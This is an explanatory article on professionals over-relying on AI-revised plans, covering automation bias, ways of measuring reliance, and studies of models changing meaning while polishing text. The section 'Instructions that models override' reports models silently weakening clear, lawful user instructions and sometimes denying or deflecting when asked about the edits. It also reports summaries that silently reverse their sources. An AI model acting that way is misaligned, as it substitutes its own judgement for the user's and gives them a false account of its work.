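# Over-reliance on AI-revised plans: why polished revisions can displace professional judgement

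## What is over-reliance on an AI-revised plan?

Over-reliance on an AI-revised plan occurs when a professional asks a language model to improve a plan and then adopts changes that make the plan worse. A language model is the software that writes the replies in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Teachers use these models to revise lesson plans, nurses to revise care plans, and managers to revise project proposals. Since at least the 1990s, psychologists have studied the errors people make when they follow machines, at first mostly in cockpits. Only a few studies, all recent, have examined how people review a model's revisions to their own writing.

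Suppose a primary-school teacher is taking a class to a nature reserve. One pupil, Leila, has a severe nut allergy and owns two adrenaline injectors, pen-shaped devices for treating a dangerous allergic reaction. The teacher's plan is clumsily written, but it contains two vital instructions: staff must check every packed lunch before anyone eats, and Mr Osei carries the second injector. The teacher pastes the plan into a model and asks for something clearer and more professional. The model returns a document with headings, a tidy timetable and no spelling mistakes. However, the new version changes "must" to "should" in the instruction to check packed lunches. It also adds a general assurance that emergency medication will be available throughout the visit, but omits the line about Mr Osei.

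The teacher's document is a plan: it sets out who will do what, and under what conditions. The model returned a revision, meaning a changed version of a text that a person wrote, as distinct from a draft that the model writes from scratch. Most of what changed is polish, an improvement in grammar, wording, layout and tone that need not improve the substance. The two alterations to the allergy arrangements are silent changes. They alter the meaning, the teacher did not ask for them, and the model did not report them. (Real models do this too: Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, show one altering the conclusion of a student's essay when the request covered only grammar.)

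Neither change looks like a mistake to someone who doesn't know the class. The teacher knows that Leila tends to leave her bag on the coach, that the class will split into two groups after lunch, and that Mr Osei is the only adult who will stay with Leila's group. None of this is in the plan. It is part of the teacher's professional judgement, a trained person's decision about what suits this case, which draws partly on knowledge that nobody wrote down. Nothing in the request showed that the line about Mr Osei was more important than the line about wellington boots.

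Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong or unsuitable, as the teacher would by adopting the revision as it stands. Throwing away the whole revision, including its clear timetable, would be under-reliance, which means rejecting or spoiling output that is right. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish over-reliance, a behaviour, from trust, an attitude. A teacher can distrust the model and still accept the revision without checking it properly because the coach leaves in ten minutes. Cognitive surrender, Shaw and Nave's term for adopting a model's output as one's own with minimal scrutiny, can also lead to over-reliance.

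Alberdi et al. (2009) object that the term "over-reliance" suggests a misleading picture of why people err with computer support, and that organisations then respond with training or new procedures, which deal with only some of the causes. The objection seems fair, and it is a good reason to use the term for the outcome without assuming a cause.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of searching for information oneself. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their collaborators developed the idea through aviation research in the 1990s, when cockpit computers had begun to calculate routes and diagnose faults. *Automation Bias*, their study of pilots in simulated flights, describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, such as reading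 the computer's message without checking the gauges.

This leads to two kinds of error: following a wrong output (a commission error) and missing something because the system did not flag it (an omission error).

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students performed monitoring and tracking tasks on a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses, and half had only the gauges and a map. The experimenters told the first group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid gave no message for six of the hundred events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. For six other events, the aid gave a recommendation that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed this bad advice 3.92 times on average, and nearly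 a quarter of them followed it every time.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall because the aid was right on the other 88 events. About 89% of their responses were correct, compared with 84% for students without it. People can therefore over-rely on a tool and still perform better with it than without it.

Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported on pilots who saw a false engine-fire message during a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, though they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

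Both errors can occur with a revised plan. A teacher who adopts "should" where the plan needs "must" makes a commission error, because they accept a wrong word that is on the page. The missing line about Mr Osei is harder to classify. If the tool marks the deletion in red and the teacher clicks "accept", that is also a commission error. If the tool returns a clean page with no marked changes, failing to notice the deletion looks much more like an omission error.

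A purer case of omission is a gap that was in the plan before the model revised it. Suppose the reserve has no phone signal and the teacher's plan never explained how staff would call an ambulance. The model tidies the paragraph on emergencies but does not point out the gap. If the teacher assumes the plan is complete because it looks polished, they have made an omission error, even though the model did not make that paragraph worse.

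Researchers have since applied the two terms to other professions. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an omission is a prescribing error that the clinician misses because no alert appeared. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, uses "omission" for cases where psychologists fail to act because the AI did not prompt them. The prescribing study also mentions earlier work in which some people made commission errors even after looking at information that could have corrected them, so a failure to check can't fully explain these errors.

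### How researchers measure it

Suppose a tool lists a revision change by change, and someone who knows the case has sorted the changes into good ones and harmful ones. Two rates then describe how the author handled them:

- over-reliance rate = harmful changes accepted / harmful changes shown
- under-reliance rate = good changes rejected / good changes shown

Say the revision contains 40 changes and the author decides as follows.

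| Changes | Shown | Accepted | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Harmful | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| All | 40 | 36 | 4 |

The over-reliance rate is 8/10, or 80%, and the under-reliance rate is 2/30, or about 7%. The author decided 30 of the 40 changes correctly, keeping 28 good ones and rejecting 2 harmful ones. Accepting all 40 without reading them would also have scored 30. By this measure, reviewing beats blanket acceptance only if the author rejects more harmful changes than good ones, and here the author rejected two of each.

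The count treats every change as equal, of course, and in a plan they are not. If one of the two refused changes was the loss of Mr Osei, the review was well worth doing. (Whether it is worth doing in general depends also on the cost of checking.)

The author in the table accepted 36 of 40 changes, or 90%, but that figure alone doesn't show over-reliance. If another revision had 36 good changes and 4 harmful ones, an author who accepted only the good ones would also have a 90% acceptance rate, and both error rates would be zero. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same point about 22 experiments on people taking AI advice. Many researchers record how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer, but neither number shows whether the AI was right.

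The amount of AI text in a finished document has the same weakness. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), about 28–30% of the text in writers' final drafts was AI-generated, but that figure doesn't show whether they were wise to take it. Light editing is also ambiguous. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), researchers edited abstracts of scientific papers, some written by a model and some by other people. When nobody told them the source, they edited the model's abstracts less. Expert reviewers were no less willing to accept the results, so the researchers may have edited less because the model's abstracts needed less work, not because they relied on the model too much.

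*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) is the best source for real over-reliance and under-reliance rates. Students on a university data-science course each wrote a short proposal for analysing educational data, which is a plan in the sense above. A model then suggested eight revisions to each proposal, four of which the researchers had told it to make flawed. One cited a fabricated or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended an irrelevant data source, one misinterpreted a possible result, and one put the main hypothesis after a long stretch of background. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones and 81% of the sound ones, so their over-reliance rate was 65% and their under-reliance rate was 19%.

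With four good and four bad suggestions, those students decided about 58% correctly, slightly better than the 50% they would have scored by accepting everything. But that gain depends on half the suggestions being bad. If the same two rates applied to the 40 changes in the table, the students would get about 28 right, two fewer than by accepting every change.

Rates from different studies are hard to compare, partly because researchers divide by different things. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where teams answered questions with AI help, the AI misled teams in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. That is far below the 65%, but it is a share of all the teams' correct first answers, including those where the AI gave no bad advice to resist. When two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, the figure rose above 10%. Similarly, dividing the invented author's eight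 bad acceptances by all 40 changes would reduce the 80% to 20% with no difference in behaviour.

Reliance is also hard to tell from agreement. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases where the user's first decision differed from the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance can't be inferred when the two decisions coincide. Revisions make differences easier to identify because the author's own text records the first decision, and every change shows where the model departed from it. Still, the teacher may judge the new timetable plainly better, which is agreement on the merits.

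The word "harmful" is probably the weakest part of both formulas. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have used these measures mostly on tasks with a fixed right answer, and have hardly explored how to measure reliance on generated text. A text can be partly right, and a reader can accept one clause and reject the next. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest recording acceptance piece by piece and running controlled studies with seeded errors, which are faults that researchers plant to see whether reviewers find them. The researchers in such a study know in advance what is wrong, but outside an experiment somebody who knows Leila's class has to say which deletion was dangerous.

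### What people review in these studies

Tao's students reviewed suggestions about their own text. They knew what they had meant and could compare each suggestion with it, so their situation is the closest to the teacher's. But they were not professionals, and they saw each suggestion separately, whereas a teacher who pastes in a whole plan may get back a whole new plan with no list of what changed.

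Other experiments use a draft that the model wrote. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review a model's plan for a writing task and the draft that followed from it, some with deliberately added errors such as a missing step. (A cognitive forcing function is a step in a tool that makes the user think about an output before going on.) These reviewers had no earlier version to compare with, so they could notice a missing step only if they knew it should be there. That should make faults harder to find than in a revision. But an author who recognises her own plan may skim it and see what she remembers writing. It is unclear which effect is larger.

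A colleague's polished text is another case, because it need not involve a machine. Experiments with such text can show how good prose alone affects a reader's judgement, but not whether people defer to a model because it is a model. The human-written abstracts in the experiment by Hazra and colleagues are close to this case, except that their editors did not know the original authors and could not ask them what they meant.

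Much of the evidence concerns answers to questions, such as a diagnosis, a classification or a quiz answer. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed studies of physicians working with AI and found that accuracy fell sharply both when the AI's suggestion was wrong and when the AI missed a cancer, the same two errors seen in the cockpit. The evidence for that harm came from small or otherwise limited studies. An answer in these experiments is usually right or wrong, but a line in a plan often isn't, so we can learn little from their percentages about how many bad changes a teacher would accept. Many of the experiments are also limited evidence about professionals, because in 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, many of them doing tasks unrelated to any expertise they had.

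## What does a model change when asked to improve a text?

When people ask a model to improve a text in general, it replaces much of the wording and sometimes changes what the author meant. It changes far less when asked only to correct grammar, but still occasionally reverses the meaning of a sentence.

### Revisions of student essays

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, then revised them after an expert commented on each one. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the experts' comments to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) and compared the results with the students' own second drafts. Those second drafts give a fair idea of what each writer would have done with the same advice and no model.

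The researchers tried five instructions: a general revision, a "minimal" edit, a grammar correction, an expansion with more detail, and a completion, in which the model saw only the first paragraph and wrote the rest. Unsurprisingly, the last two changed the essays most, since they require new content.

The team measured changes in meaning with embedding models, which turn each text into a long list of numbers. These numbers place each essay at a point in a space, where texts with similar content lie close together. The team reduced this space to two dimensions, keeping the directions in which the essays varied most, and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The arrows for students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions. The arrows for the models' revisions were mostly long and nearly parallel, and they ended in a region that contained no student essays.

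The result for "minimal" edits is less alarming than the name suggests, because the prompt was "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". Someone who wants a light edit is unlikely to ask for that. The shifts were much smaller when the prompt requested only grammar corrections. Measured with one embedding model, GPT-5 mini's shift was about 0.05 for a grammar correction and at least 0.24 for the "minimal" rewrite.

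The experts' comments also affected how much the model changed the essays. When measured with a second embedding model, GPT-5 mini's grammar corrections moved the essays by 0.042 when it received the comments and by 0.013 when it did not. Some comments concerned claims and evidence, so the model had conflicting requests to correct the grammar and to respond to criticism of the content. The paper's headline finding, that models alter meaning even when asked only for grammar corrections, comes from the version with comments, so it probably overstates what happens when someone pastes in a plan and asks for a grammar check.

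Distance between embeddings is also a crude measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Replacing half the words can change the embedding a lot even if every claim stays the same, while changing "must" to "should" will hardly change it.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared word use with a measure that is zero when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as they have less in common. Students' revisions of their own essays mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku averaged 0.476 for general revisions, and the three models averaged between 0.57 and 0.62 for "minimal" rewrites. General revisions also cut the number of pronouns by 40–60%, while students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Losing "I" and "we" makes an essay less personal, and in a plan it may also remove the only record of who agreed to do something.

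In one grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed a student's reason for opposing self-driving cars. The student had written that the advantages of the cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", and that "perhaps" the country was not ready for them. Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", removed "perhaps", and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The new sentence doesn't make sense, because drawbacks smaller than the benefits are a reason to go ahead, but it reads smoothly enough that a hurried author could miss the problem.

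In another essay, a student listed objections to self-driving cars, including a learning curve and lost profits in other parts of the economy, before concluding in favour of them. GPT-5 mini's general revision kept the conclusion but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology was imperfect and would need development and regulation. Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed a writer's conclusion, but they support this with examples, not a count.

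The same team ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote alone, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of those 55 had the model write a large share of the text. The proportion of neutral essays, which argued neither for nor against, was 69% higher in relative terms among these heavy users than among people who wrote alone. The heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with them.

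This is weaker evidence about revision than the 86 essays, because the heavy users were mostly getting drafts from the model. They had also chosen to use it heavily, and people with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write.

### Requests that lead to new content

Some conferences let researchers who review each other's papers use a model to polish a review, but not to supply its content. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could enforce that rule. They took human reviews from 2017 or earlier and asked models to improve the grammar, flow and clarity. To their surprise, the models occasionally added points the reviewer had not made.

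Three features of the request led to this:

- attaching the paper under review
- not telling the model to preserve the technical content
- setting a word limit above the length of the reviewer's draft

The team began with requests that had all three features and removed them one at a time, using another model to judge whether each polished review contained anything new. The effect of the word limit is the least obvious. Models tended to write up to the limit, so if a reviewer has written 350 words and allows 500, the model is likely to add about 150 words of its own.

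A manager could easily make the same request by accident. She might attach the funder's guidance to a one-page project proposal, ask the model to make the proposal more professional, and mention that the limit is two pages. If the model fills the second page with monthly progress meetings and a risk register, the proposal now includes commitments that nobody has agreed to.

For their main tests, Saha and colleagues withheld the paper from the models, told them to preserve the content, and discarded any result more than 1.25 times as long as the original. These precautions guard against additions better than against deletions and substitutions, since a review can lose an important qualification without getting longer.

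Daniël Janssen and colleagues at Utrecht University compared ChatGPT with professional editors on business letters. Petrova (2026) reports in *Can artificial intelligence replace your company's editor?* that they gave four Dutch letters, on subjects such as maternity leave and sickness benefits, to three editors with over twenty years' experience each. The editors made the letters easier to read and introduced no factual errors.

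ChatGPT's results depended on the instruction. When the researchers asked for a "reader-focused" text, it invented information. For example, in a letter about an employee's maternity leave, it congratulated the employer on the forthcoming expansion of the team. An eight-step instruction based on the way the editors worked led to several errors about the payment of medical benefits. Asking for level B1, an intermediate level on the European scale of language ability, worked best. Those versions were nearly as readable as the editors' and kept the original meaning.

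The longest and most detailed instruction did worse than the one about reading level, which counts against Petrova's conclusion that models need highly specific instructions. Perhaps asking for B1 worked because it concerns only the language, while "reader-focused" leaves room for friendly additions. But with four letters and one attempt at each, the ranking could easily be due to chance.

### Damage over many edits

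People seldom stop at one revision. They ask for a clearer version, then a shorter one, then one in the format the head office wants. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, studied how errors build up over a series of revisions. They ran 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a test they built from real documents in 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and music notation.

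Laban and colleagues tested models on edits that can be reversed, so that nobody had to write out the correct result of every edit to score them. In one test, the model splits a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a fresh session, it then merges the files back into one, in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts, so any difference in content is damage. The scoring software ignores harmless changes. In a recipe, for example, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply.

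Each document went through ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, finished with scores of 80.9, 73.1 and 71.5 out of 100. They lost about 25% of the content on average, compared with about 50% across all 19 models.

If the same fraction *r* of a document survived every interaction, then:

*r*^20 = 0.75, so *r* = 0.75^(1/20) ≈ 0.986

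That is a loss of about 1.4% per interaction on average, but the loss was larger in the early interactions, which matters for someone who wants only one or two revisions. A steady loss of 1.4% would leave a score of about 97 after two interactions, but the three models averaged about 95.

The bigger problem is that few documents lost close to the average amount. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points. These failures caused 81% to 86% of the total damage for the three best models. On the first round trip, GPT-5.4 had a critical failure in 13.9% of cases and lost 5.7 points on average. If critical failures also caused 81% of that loss, the documents they affected lost about 33 points on average, and the rest lost little more than 1 point.

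An author who carefully checks three revisions and finds nothing wrong has learned less about the model's reliability than it seems. Most revisions would look fine even if the model sometimes made serious errors, and the fourth may ruin the accounts. The damage may also be harder to spot with better models. Weaker models did damage mostly by deleting content, which visibly shortens a document, whereas the strongest did it mostly by introducing errors, such as wrong figures, into content they kept.

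These results do not measure polishing, since half of the edits undo the previous one, which few people would ask for, and the test does not cover planning work. Models did worse at splitting, merging and reclassifying material than at making local changes to the text, so asking a model to improve the wording of a plan is probably safer than asking it to reorganise one. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of roughly 750 words and 59.9 on documents ten times as long. Its score in the main test rose from 71.5 to 77.8 when related but unneeded files were left out, which is another reason not to attach background documents when asking for polish.

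Microsoft Research's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026), calls the benchmark a stress test and notes that commercial products can reduce the damage with checking steps and specialised tools. The 25% figure describes the best models of early 2026, which newer ones have overtaken. OpenAI's models had improved from 14.7 to 71.5 on this test in 16 months, so today's models would probably lose less.

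### Instructions that models override

Better models won't necessarily make fewer silent changes, because some of these changes don't come from a lack of ability. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, December 2026) reports a test of 15 recent models on 145 clear and lawful workplace instructions, such as to draft payment terms the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered what the user had asked for in 42.8% of cases, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%.

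The models were writing drafts to order, not revising existing text, and the rates must depend heavily on which instructions the test used. Still, the gap between models is large, and two of the most capable did worst. AlShikh also challenged the Claude models on 65 of their changes. In about three quarters of these cases the model acknowledged substituting its own judgement, but in a fifth it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats. It is therefore worth asking a model what it changed, but the answer can be wrong.

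Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They asked models to summarise pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which agreed with what the model had learned in one version and contradicted it in the other. A faithful summary reports the claim either way. Every model was less faithful when the claim contradicted its training, and the gap tended to be bigger for larger models within a family. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave acceptable summaries of about 99% of the documents that agreed with its training but only 66.7% of those that contradicted it.

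Some of the failures were open refusals, which are easy to notice. Others were silent changes, such as replacing "confirmed" with "claims" or stating the opposite of the source in the summary. In Tulu 3 70B, an open model, the rate of silent reversals on safety-related and socially sensitive documents rose from 6.2% to 46.9% after a stage of training that taught it to prefer some answers over others.

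Zahraei and colleagues did not test plans, where most instructions are neither true nor false. But professional judgement often means departing from the usual rule for reasons specific to the case. A physiotherapist may tell one patient to keep exercising through mild pain when the general advice is to stop. If the tendency carries over to revisions, a model would soften this sort of instruction.

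### Which parts of a plan are at risk

Conditions, exceptions, named people, thresholds and hedges seem especially likely to disappear when a model makes a sentence shorter or more fluent. The lines below are from an invented care plan for a man in a residential home.

| Part of the plan | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Condition | Take him into the garden only if two staff are on shift. | Take him into the garden regularly. |
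| Exception | Knock before going in, except at the 2 a.m. check. | Always knock before going in. |
| Named person | Ruth phones his daughter on Fridays. | Staff keep the family informed. |
| Threshold | Call the doctor if he drinks less than 800 ml in a day. | Call the doctor if he is not drinking enough. |
| Hedge | He may be in pain when he refuses to stand. | He refuses to stand because he is in pain. |

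Nobody seems to have counted how often models make each of these changes to real plans, so the table lists changes to look for but not how common they are. The evidence is best for hedges, which are easy to mistake for padding. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) cites the linguist Ken Hyland's view that writers hedge to be precise as well as cautious. In the care plan, staff can see from the word "may" that nobody has established why the man won't stand. Without it, they might give him painkillers and stop looking for another cause.

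Models can hedge too little or too much. Claude Haiku deleted the student's "perhaps", but in the school-trip plan a "must" had become a "should". *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares 62,811 sections of medical notes drafted by AI with the versions that clinicians approved. Clinicians had changed the hedging in about one section in ten. They made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain, which suggests that the drafts overstated things somewhat more often than they understated them.

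## Why does polish make faults harder to see?

Polish can hide faults in two ways. Readers tend to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better than it is, and they take careful prose as a sign that somebody thought carefully. Evidence supports both explanations, but the experiment most similar to reviewing a revised plan, in which people reviewed a flawed work proposal, fits the second better.

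### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists many things that affect it, including the contrast between text and background, the font and the legibility of handwriting. None of these affects whether a statement is true.

A reader finds a sentence easy to read, doesn't notice why, and credits the ease to the content. Ease is often a fair clue to truth, because people usually meet true statements more often than false ones, and familiar statements are easier to read. It misleads when the ease comes from something else, such as the typeface or a language model's edits.

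In the classic experiment, reported in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which stand out against white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to see. Students were more likely to judge a statement true when its colour was easy to see. The effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement, which also makes it easier to read, has an average effect nearly four times as large.

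People can unlearn the habit of treating easy reading as a sign of truth. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught participants to associate easy reading with falsehood instead, and participants learned this more readily when the ease came from colour contrast than when it came from repetition. A revised plan has both kinds of ease, because the layout is clean and the author has already read most of the content several times. An author who has learned to distrust slick prose may therefore still trust their own material too readily.

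Unlike these statements, an instruction in a plan, such as "Staff should check packed lunches", is neither true nor false, so fluency would have to make the instruction seem adequate or the plan seem complete. Perhaps more importantly, an awkward sentence makes people stop and reread, which gives them another chance to notice a fault. Readers are unlikely to stumble over "Staff keep the family informed", the line that replaced Ruth's Friday phone call in the care plan. This second explanation seems plausible, but the colour experiments don't test it.

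Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested longer texts in *Beyond "Made with AI"*. Eighty-one people with no expertise in silk, matcha or quantum computing read polished summaries about them and rated how factual each was, from 0 to 10. Some summaries were accurate, and others contained invented details such as a "Hua Dynasty". Without any label, the summaries with invented details averaged 6.28 and the accurate ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. One participant judged accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed".

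Zhang and colleagues' experiment can't show that readers fall into a "fluency trap", as they conclude, because every summary was polished and people might have done just as badly with clumsy ones. Among the unlabelled summaries, the fabricated ones were about silk and matcha and the only accurate one was about quantum computing, so the comparison can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of topic.

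*Lost Before Translation* (2026) is more useful here because it compares original texts with versions passed from one AI model to another. Readers found the models' versions more credible and trustworthy, whether the original was hedged or assertive. The models tended to make hedged language more assertive, so readers may have responded to stronger claims rather than to smoother prose. That explanation works less well for texts that were already assertive. Readers' intentions to act on the texts did not rise to match their ratings.

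### Polish as a sign of effort

Before language models, a clear and specific page of writing took time. Someone who understood the job could write it more easily than someone who didn't, so a good page was some evidence of the thought behind it. Economists call this a costly signal, and it works only while it is hard to fake. A model can now write the same page for a careful author and a careless one.

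In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured this change on Freelancer.com, where people apply for small coding jobs with a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to score each proposal, mainly on how closely it engaged with the job. Before ChatGPT, raising the score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. Employers had good reason to value tailored proposals, because workers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them more and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

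By 2024 the same improvement was worth only $14.85, and a proposal's score no longer predicted how the job would turn out. Among proposals from the platform's own AI writing tool, those that took longer were less tailored. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often.

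However, employers had valued tailoring. They had placed no detectable value on a group of more general qualities, including clear English and a professional tone, which counts against the idea that readers simply trust good grammar. But a model can also make writing look tailored. If it gives the school-trip plan a section headed "Supporting Leila", the plan looks as though somebody has thought hard about Leila, even if the revision leaves out Mr Osei and the second injector.

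Employers on the platform learned to discount tailoring as a signal. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the link between tailoring and an employer's decision to contact the applicant weakened by 52% after the AI tool arrived. It weakened even for letters written without the tool, and more so among employers who had hired before. Employers relied more on applicants' work histories. But these employers had about 50 applications per job to compare and past ratings to consult, while someone reading a single revised plan has neither.

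Readers who have no reason to suspect that AI helped with a text still seem to give the writer credit for it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 10,017 people to rate paragraphs of political opinion, without mentioning AI to them. On 100-point scales, readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative than paragraphs the same writers had written alone. They also thought the writers were more confident and better educated when AI had helped.

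The model wrote some of these paragraphs by expanding a few bullet points. When it only improved or rewrote the writer's own paragraph at the same length, ratings shifted about half as much on average. In a separate experiment, 802 readers could entrust up to 20p of real money to a paragraph's author, who might return a profit. They entrusted 1.56p more when a model had written the paragraph.

Some workers take advantage of this. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work. Of the accounts that discussed how much labour had gone into a piece of work, 82% described hiding it or letting others misjudge it. One software developer "had AI do all the work" while appearing to lead the project.

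Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, introduced the popular term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance. In the accompanying survey of 1,150 US desk workers, reported in BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% had received workslop in the previous month and spent nearly two hours dealing with each case. Respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received, and 53% admitted sending it at least sometimes.

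These figures rest on people's memories and their guesses about what a colleague had done, and BetterUp sells coaching to companies. The bigger problem is that people could report only the workslop they recognised, so the survey missed any that fooled them. The survey is decent evidence that empty documents waste colleagues' time, but it can't show how often polish hides a fault.

### A flawed proposal in three versions

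In 2026, the workplace software company Atlassian tested whether polish hides faults. Its researchers recruited 950 full-time knowledge workers and analysed 903 responses after removing suspicious ones. Each person reviewed a proposal, supposedly from a colleague, to build a self-help website that would reduce IT support requests.

The researchers had planted two flaws in the proposal. It included no way of getting employees to use the website, and it measured success by visits instead of by a fall in support requests. Both are flaws of substance that proofreading would not fix.

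Reviewers saw one of three versions at random: a rough one, one that AI had polished, or the polished one with the words "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback. The polishing corrected the grammar, added formatting and replaced plain words with business language. Compared with people who read the rough version, reviewers of the polished version without the label:

- were 22% less likely to flag the missing adoption strategy and 15% less likely to flag the wrong measure of success
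- spent 62% more time on the review and read 31% more slowly
- were 18% less willing to give feedback

They also thought more highly of the author's effort and were more likely to consider the draft finished. Atlassian gives percentages for the two polished versions and ratios for the rough one, which imply roughly the following figures.

| Reviewers' judgement | Rough | Polished | Polished, with label |
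| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The author put in high effort | about 38% | 64% | 69% |
| The draft is highly finalised | about 15% | 37% | 21% |

According to Atlassian, the label almost entirely removed the harm, and reviewers were as willing to give feedback as they were on the rough version. The company does not separately report how many flaws these reviewers found. The label also came with an explicit request for criticism, which might have worked by itself. Still, a label is easy to add, and writers who used it lost no credit for effort.

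The most surprising result is that reviewers spent longer on the polished text but found fewer flaws, which counts against the simple explanation that people skim polished text because it looks finished. Processing fluency doesn't explain this well either, since the polished version seems to have been harder to read. Its business language may have slowed reviewers down. Judging by the two timing figures, it also appears to have been longer, so the flaws may have been harder to find among the extra words.

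The results better fit the idea of polish as a signal. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found something similar in research papers, where prose can be both impressive and hard to read. Papers with longer words and sentences were more likely to be published if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. This is only a correlation, in data that end in June 2024, but it suggests that difficult prose is no longer the sign of good work it once was.

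Another possible explanation for Atlassian's result is that reviewers noticed some flaws but didn't mention them. The researchers counted a flaw as found only if the reviewer mentioned it, and people may hesitate to tell a colleague that an apparently finished proposal has a major gap. Willingness to give feedback fell by 18%, about as much as the detection of flaws, which is consistent with this explanation.

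A language model classified the written answers, and Atlassian doesn't report that anyone checked the classifications. Random classification errors would tend to shrink a real difference between the groups rather than create one, so this worries me less than the missing base rates would suggest.

The missing base rates are a bigger problem. If half the readers of the rough version caught the first flaw, then 39% of the polished group did, which would be a serious loss. If only 10% of the rough group caught it, then about 8% of the polished group did, and the main finding would be that hardly anyone catches such flaws in any version. Atlassian doesn't publish significance tests either.

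The differences by age and seniority need the same caution. Detection fell steeply among entry-level staff and people under 30, but did not change meaningfully among managers or people over 45. Atlassian concludes that experience makes people largely immune, but the study could have missed a real effect among older reviewers. With about 300 people per version, each version might have had only 100 people from a given age group. In groups that small, even a fall from 50% to 39% could be chance.

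The effect should be weaker when teachers review a revision of their own plan, because they know the model did the polishing in seconds and they have no colleague to offend. But they thought hard about the original, and may assume that the revision still contains all of that thought.

### Finished-looking output in everyday use

The AI Fluency Index (Anthropic, 2026), from the company that makes Claude, covers 9,830 conversations in which people brought Claude their own requests during one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Anthropic used a model to record whether users showed each of 11 behaviours that the company considers signs of skilled use.

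Users who received artifacts gave more careful instructions. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning.

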